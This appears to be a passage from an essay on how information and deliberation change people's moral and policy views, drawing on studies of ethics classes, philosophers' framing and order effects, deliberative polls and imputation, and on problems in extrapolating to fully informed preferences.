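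In both essays, the author describes severe suffering, points to something readers enjoy, and argues that the enjoyment doesn't justify letting the suffering continue. Students who responded only to the logic should have responded similarly to both, unless they saw a moral difference between causing harm and failing to prevent it, as many people do. Ordering a different lunch is also much easier than continuing to give money away for as long as anyone is poor, and people may look harder for flaws in an argument when accepting it would require a greater sacrifice.

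Older research gives little reason to expect that ethics teaching generally has large effects. *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, 2013) found only four usable studies of behaviour, two on honesty in the laboratory and two on donations to student charities. Together they suggested no overall effect, but Schwitzgebel thought the evidence was too limited to support any conclusion.

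### What does long training do?

Professional philosophers spend far more time on moral arguments than two hours on one essay. They have come across most of the well-known arguments and replies, and have practised looking for inconsistencies in their own views. If arguments bring people closer to their informed preferences, philosophers' moral judgements should depend less than other people's on accidents such as the wording of a question.

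Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this with pairs of cases that philosophers know well. In one case, someone can switch a runaway railway car onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a person into the car's path. Most people judge pushing more harshly, although in both cases one person dies and five are saved. One traditional justification is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect.

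The order in which philosophers saw the two cases affected their answers about as much as it affected other people's. Philosophers who saw the pushing case first were more likely to judge the two acts equally good or bad. The order also influenced whether philosophers then accepted the doctrine of double effect. It didn't influence whether they accepted every other principle, and the researchers call the evidence on principles tentative.

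In a follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman questioned 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They added a test of whether wording affects people's choices. Suppose a disease is expected to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 of them, and another has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. People tend to choose the first. But if they read instead that 600 will die under the first programme, they tend to choose the second, even though only the wording has changed.

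The wording and order of the cases both had substantial effects on philosophers' answers, and these effects were no smaller than those on other academics. They were also no smaller among philosophers who said that they were experts on these issues or that they already had a stable opinion. The researchers told half of the participants to consider other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. This didn't reduce the effects either, though a 15-second wait is a weak test of reflection.

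*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021) compared moral philosophers with laypeople on five kinds of misleading presentation. In one case, a man can make a noise to divert a shark away from five swimmers, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Some participants read that the noise would result in the swimmers "being saved", and others that it would result in the fisherman "being killed". The wording clearly affected laypeople but had no significant effect on philosophers. In a problem like the one about the disease, the wording influenced both groups.

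Across all five cases, the effect was smaller for philosophers than for laypeople, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Wiegmann also accepted that the shark result wouldn't be significant after correcting for the number of tests, in reply to a comment from Schwitzgebel. Philosophers may have a small advantage over laypeople, but it is much smaller than a chess master's advantage over a beginner.

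These results cast some doubt on the hope that enough argument would give each person a single, settled moral view. They suggest that even after years of study, some judgements are unsteady enough for a trivial reminder to change them. Someone with a perfect memory, who could keep every case in mind at once, might not be affected by such reminders. The experiments don't quite test Railton's "big if", which was whether the order in which a person learns things matters. Most of these philosophers had met both railway cases many times before, and the questionnaire only changed which one they had just been thinking about.

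### Are philosophers different to begin with?

Philosophers differ from other people in some moral views. Earlier research by Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is morally bad, though they reported eating it about as often. If philosophers are well informed, this difference in views might show in which direction other people's views would change if they had met the same arguments.

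But people choose to become philosophers, and the ones who do may have been unusual before they studied philosophy. Someone who worries about animals at eighteen may be more likely to take an ethics class, enjoy it and stay in the field. The same problem affects comparisons between people with high and low scores on political knowledge tests, and it may be worse here because far fewer people become philosophers than follow the news.

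Schulz, Cokely and Feltz found in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (2011) that experts' judgements about free will varied with their personality, as laypeople's do. If certain personalities are more common in philosophy departments, some views may be popular there because of who joined rather than what they learned.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study in which philosophers did better than others on short maths problems that have a tempting wrong answer. People who already reason carefully may be more likely to choose philosophy, so training may not explain the difference. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also cite a study in which undergraduates did no better on a well-known test of logical reasoning after taking a 40-hour course in formal logic.

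In the case of meat, the classroom experiments help to separate these explanations. Students who hadn't chosen a career in philosophy moved towards the view that is more common among philosophers, so philosophers' training probably explains at least some of the difference between them and other professors. How much it explains is unknown, because no experiment has randomly assigned people to the years of ethics training that philosophers receive.

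On many other questions, philosophers' views can't indicate which way more information would move people, because philosophers still disagree after long study. For example, teachers commonly present the arguments for and against utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, and leave students to decide. Philosophers on both sides already know the standard arguments, and many have spent years answering each other's objections. If either side is missing an argument, a semester's teaching probably wouldn't supply it.

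## How far can the measured changes be extended?

Few people will ever study a policy for as long as philosophers have studied utilitarianism. Survey experimenters typically give people a fact or two, and the organisers of a deliberative poll give them a weekend to learn about and discuss an issue. Imputation studies count people as informed if they get a top score on a short test. An informed extrapolation is an estimate of what people would want if they knew far more than any of these methods requires.

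The obvious way to predict how people's views would change if they learned more is to extend the changes that researchers have measured. If a weekend of discussion makes people less keen on prison, perhaps a year would make them even less keen. This assumes that later information would change views in the same direction as earlier information, whoever chose it. It also assumes that the measured change wasn't a passing reaction, and that people's values would stay much the same as they learned.

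The end point would be what Luskin and Sood call a person's authentic preference. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin and colleagues use nearly the same idea under the name "full-consideration attitude", and define how appropriate an opinion is by how close it comes:

appropriateness = 1 − |*A* − *F*|

Here *A* is the person's present opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, and *F* is the opinion she would hold with unlimited information and reflection. Suppose she moves from 0.4 to 0.5 over a weekend. If *F* is 0.9, the appropriateness of her opinion rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If *F* is 0.42, she has overshot, and appropriateness falls from 0.98 to 0.92. Researchers observe the same move in both cases, and Luskin and colleagues accept that nobody ever knows *F*.

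### Adding up facts

Suppose 20 facts are relevant to a policy, and learning any one of them moves support by 3 points. If all 20 move support in the same direction, learning them all moves it by 60 points. If each is equally likely to raise or lower support, most of the effects cancel, and the typical total change (the root mean square) is 3 × √20, or about 13 points. If 14 raise support and six lower it, support rises by 24 points.

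A researcher who tests one of these facts finds a 3-point shift in every case. She can't even be confident about the direction of the total, because in the last case six of the 20 possible experiments would show a shift in the opposite direction.

The 60-point total is also impossible if support starts at 50%. On the log-odds scale from Althaus's model, a fact that raises support from 50% to 53% adds 0.12. Twenty such facts would raise support to about 92%, a shift of 42 points.

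A large shift in one direction is more likely if many people share the same false beliefs. Luskin and Sood discuss the false claim that Barack Obama's health care law set up "death panels". If one side has spread many such claims, correcting them all could change support substantially. There is less reason to expect a large shift from telling people facts they have never come across.

The effect of one fact can also depend on what else a person knows. Someone who already knows that prison is expensive learns little from a second figure about its cost. But a person with three reasons for opposing immigration may not change her view at all until she learns that all three are mistaken. In Gilens's experiments on prison spending, general knowledge and a specific fact moved opinion in opposite directions. The total effect of many facts could therefore be smaller or larger than the sum of their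 separate effects, or have the opposite sign.

A true correction can even move someone away from his authentic preference. Luskin and Sood imagine a person who "knew" only that the health care law included death panels, and who would still have opposed it if he had known all the facts. If he learned only that the law had no such panels, he might start to support it. His belief would then be more accurate but his preference less authentic, at least until he learned the rest.

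### More than one dose

Some studies measured opinions at several stages, which shows whether later information kept moving opinions in the same direction. In the New Haven poll, which covered an airport and the sharing of tax revenue between towns, Farrar and colleagues surveyed people at recruitment, after the first session and at the end. They scored views on revenue sharing from −1 to 1, with higher scores for people who preferred voluntary or state-encouraged sharing to each town keeping its own money.

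| Group | Change up to the end of the first session | Change over the rest of the weekend |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed revenue sharing first | +0.31 | +0.09 |
| Discussed the airport first | −0.01 | +0.32 |

Among people who started with revenue sharing, views on it kept moving in the same direction afterwards, but by less than a third as much. The comparison isn't quite fair, because for the rest of the weekend they discussed revenue sharing only in a joint session on both subjects.

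At Europolis, too, average views on immigration and climate change moved the same way during the event as they had before it. This is mild evidence that the effects of new information don't simply cancel out, since we would expect more reversals if each batch pushed views in a random direction. But in each poll, one set of organisers supplied all the official material, so the later information may have repeated or built on the earlier.

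By contrast, both groups had become less keen on expanding the airport by the end of the first session, although only one had discussed it. Neither group's views changed noticeably after that, even though the other group then spent a whole session on the subject.

Farrar and colleagues think people had already heard a lot about the airport. The region's main newspaper had run 74 articles on it in the previous year, compared with seven on revenue sharing. If the public debate had been good, most people may already have been close to their full-information views. If it had been bad, they may have been entrenched far from those views, and a much longer event might still have moved them. Views could change little over one weekend in either case, so the small change doesn't show that people would change little if they knew far more.

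### Does a weekend make people informed?

Ahlstrom-Vij reports that Althaus considers a weekend deliberative poll too short for people to acquire the background knowledge and ways of thinking of the well informed. Suppose an official tells participants that the state will reward towns for sharing revenue. Someone who has read only the briefing booklet has much less to judge that promise by than someone who has followed local politics for years and may remember whether the last such promise was kept.

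Participants don't even learn everything about the event's subject. In New Haven, the average score on eight factual questions rose from 37% to 59%, so participants still got about three wrong on average. One of the questions was whether state law allowed towns to share property tax revenue at all.

Luskin and colleagues, who defend deliberative polls, think a few days of discussion will more often reduce than reverse the distortions in people's opinions, because it can hardly undo a lifetime of influences. If a weekend takes people a fraction *k* of the way to the attitudes they would hold after full consideration, we could estimate the full change by dividing the measured change by *k*, but nobody has a way to measure *k*. The average net change in Luskin and colleagues' 21 polls was 0.092. If *k* is a half, the full change would average about 0.18. If *k* is a tenth, it would average 0.92,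 which is nearly the whole scale and far too large to believe. So either a weekend covers a fair part of the distance or the changes don't continue in a straight line.

Philosophers often imagine what people would choose under better conditions. Fishkin and Luskin defend deliberative polling on the grounds that it creates some of those conditions and lets real people answer. They claim only that this gives the results "some recommending force" for policymakers and the public.

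Imputation doesn't clearly set a higher standard. In Althaus's data from 1992, the best-informed quarter of Americans averaged 15.6 correct answers out of 18, but only 27% of them knew what office William Rehnquist held. (He was Chief Justice.)

Sturgis compared the two methods on the same respondents, and both indicated that knowledge strongly affects opinions across a range of policies. This also bears on the objection, because imputation uses the opinions of people who have had years to acquire the ways of thinking that Althaus describes, while a deliberative poll gives people only a weekend. People therefore don't seem to need years of practice before information changes their views. But two strong effects can differ in size or direction, so the comparison doesn't show that a weekend would lead people to the same opinions as long experience. Deliberative polls are probably the best approximation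 available for a short or medium extrapolation, but neither method includes anyone who knows as much as a long extrapolation would require.

### Who chooses the information?

In Guess and Coppock's experiment on the death penalty, people moved towards whichever side the evidence they were given favoured, so whoever selects the information has some control over the result.

The briefing for a deliberative poll covers proposals that are already prominent among politicians and experts, and Fishkin and Luskin want the discussion to include every view held by a significant part of the population. These are sensible rules for a public consultation, but they leave out arguments that hardly anyone has made yet. A briefing on voting rights in 1800 that followed them might well have omitted the case for letting women vote. An informed extrapolation could depend heavily on arguments like that.

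"Balance" can also mean either giving each side equal space or giving each side space in proportion to the facts that support it. Luskin and colleagues allow for both when they describe balanced beliefs as supporting opposing sides in "equal or representative proportions". In the earlier illustration, suppose that 16 of the 20 facts favour the policy and four count against it, and that someone who learned all 20 would be 36 points more likely to support it. A briefing with four facts on each side would not change her likelihood of support, while one with eight in favour and two against would raise it by 18 points. But organisers can get the proportions right only if they already know how the full set of facts divides, and the opponents on an advisory board may never agree about that. Equal space is a fair compromise, though it will tend to understate the change when the facts mostly favour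 one side.

Some of the most important information can't go into any briefing because nobody has it. Luskin and Sood distinguish facts from "debatable propositions", whose truth is still uncertain. It is a fact that Texas allows the death penalty, but they count the claim that executions deter murder as debatable. Claims about cause and effect are especially likely to be debatable, and most policies depend on them. Luskin and Sood suggest relying on expert consensus, but point out that experts once agreed the earth was flat. A person with full information would know whether executions deter murder, but we can't predict from people's responses to today's evidence which way that knowledge would push her views.

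When people choose their own information, they may learn a lot and still get a one-sided selection. Before the Danish poll on the euro, supporters and opponents of joining had each learned more of the facts that favoured their own side. Fishkin and Luskin report that during the weekend both groups learned the facts they had been missing. This is only one poll, but it suggests that a year of reading at home might take some people further from their authentic preferences than a weekend of balanced discussion would.

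Fishkin and Luskin list the effect of the briefing materials among the questions they haven't answered. They wonder what would happen if participants instead had easy access to opinion magazines such as the liberal *New Republic* and the conservative *National Review*. They think participants might learn more, but the information would be less balanced.

### Does the order matter?

The New Haven experiment varied which topic people discussed first. In total over the two stages, the group that started with revenue sharing moved by 0.40 and the group that started with the airport moved by 0.31. With fewer than 70 people in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance, and the experiment could have detected only a large effect of topic order.

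This doesn't settle Railton's "big if", because both groups could have heard the arguments about each subject in much the same order. A better test would give everyone the same facts and arguments about one policy, in randomly chosen orders. If people who heard them in different orders still disagreed after hearing everything and having time to reflect, some people would have no single informed preference. The experiments with philosophers and the railway cases give some reason to worry about this, at least for moral judgements.

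A group can have a similar problem even if each member's preferences are settled. Suppose a town is choosing among local control, voluntary sharing and required sharing. A third of the town ranks them in that order. Another third ranks voluntary sharing first, required sharing second and local control last. The rest rank required sharing first, local control second and voluntary sharing last. Two-thirds then prefer local control to voluntary sharing, two-thirds prefer voluntary to required sharing, and two-thirds prefer required sharing to local control. Whichever option wins, a majority would prefer another, so the result depends on the order of the votes.

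This can't happen if everyone's preferences are "single-peaked", meaning that the options fit on a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from her favourite in either direction. Farrar and colleagues measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fit one such line. That share rose over the weekend from 52% to 80% for revenue sharing, and from 77% to 81% for the airport. Learning about an issue may therefore make it easier to say what a group wants, even if its members still disagree.

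### What does it mean when a change fades?

In Dallas, people's views on immigration moved to the left over the weekend and had mostly moved back ten months later. Extrapolating from the weekend's change suggests that a much better-informed public would be well to the left of today's, while extrapolating from the later survey suggests very little change. Which prediction is right depends on why people's views moved back.

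Forgetting the facts is the most obvious explanation for the fading, but it may not undo a change of opinion. Althaus describes research suggesting that people often update an opinion when they hear something, then forget what they heard and keep the new opinion. He notes that this evidence comes almost entirely from experiments on a few issues. People can also remember the facts and drop the opinion, so a memory test wouldn't be enough to explain the fading.

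Researchers would learn more by going back to the participants a year later, privately reminding a random half of them of the facts, and reminding the rest of something unrelated. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Why a person went back | Effect of the reminder | Better guide to her informed preference |
|---|---|---|
| She forgot the facts | Her new view returns | Her view at the end of the event |
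| She thought it over and decided that the facts mattered less than her settled values | Little or none | Her later view |
| She had been reacting to the mood or the company | Little or none | Her later view |
| She heard opposing arguments at home | Her new view partly returns | The view she would reach after weighing both sets of arguments |

Researchers could separate the second explanation from the third by reuniting some people with their old group without giving them any information. If their views moved back towards the ones they held at the end of the event, being with the group was probably part of the cause.

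A view can last without being authentic, because friends, habits and party loyalties also influence people at home and can keep an uninformed opinion in place for decades. Without a test like this, fading is a good reason to be less confident in the weekend's results, but not to treat the informed change as zero.

### Does learning change what people value?

If people learn only how to achieve what they already value, their views should stop changing once they know which policies do that best. If learning also changes what they value, it is much harder to say what views they would end up with.

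Farrar and colleagues suggest that deliberative polls may change people's views in two ways. People may see more clearly which policies serve their existing values and interests. They may also weigh those values differently, or start to think more about the public interest than their own.

Fishkin and Luskin report some evidence that people's values and factual beliefs generally predicted their policy views better after deliberation than before. We would expect this if people were learning which policies served their goals, but it could also happen if some of them changed their values to fit a policy they had come to like.

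The New Haven results hint at the other process. City and suburban residents' views on sharing tax revenue between the city and its suburbs shifted in the same direction and by the same amount. Sharing would presumably help some towns more than others, so if people had only learned what was good for their own town, we might expect the two groups to move apart. They may have started to care more about the region as a whole, but they may also have cared about it all along, or learned that sharing would help everyone.

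Learning about the death penalty seems to leave at least one basic value unchanged, since students who took a semester-long course on it didn't change their positions on retribution. But a semester is short compared with what an extrapolation involves, and some people's values do change over a lifetime.

Ahlstrom-Vij argues that a person's informed preferences are their real ones, and uses regret to support this. A voter might vote to reduce immigration because he thinks this will help the economy, and later learn that it hurts the economy. He would regret his own vote more than other people's votes for the same policy, because he acted against what he wanted. Ahlstrom-Vij concludes that the voter never really preferred the policy.

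This is persuasive when the mistake is about means. It is less persuasive for someone who enjoyed eating meat for years without caring about animals, then came to care about them after visiting a farm. She may regret what she ate, but she wasn't acting against her own aims at the time. She may have discovered what she really valued, or her values may have changed. Luskin and Sood's definition doesn't settle which, because it defines authentic preferences as those that best serve a person's values and interests, and her values themselves may have changed.
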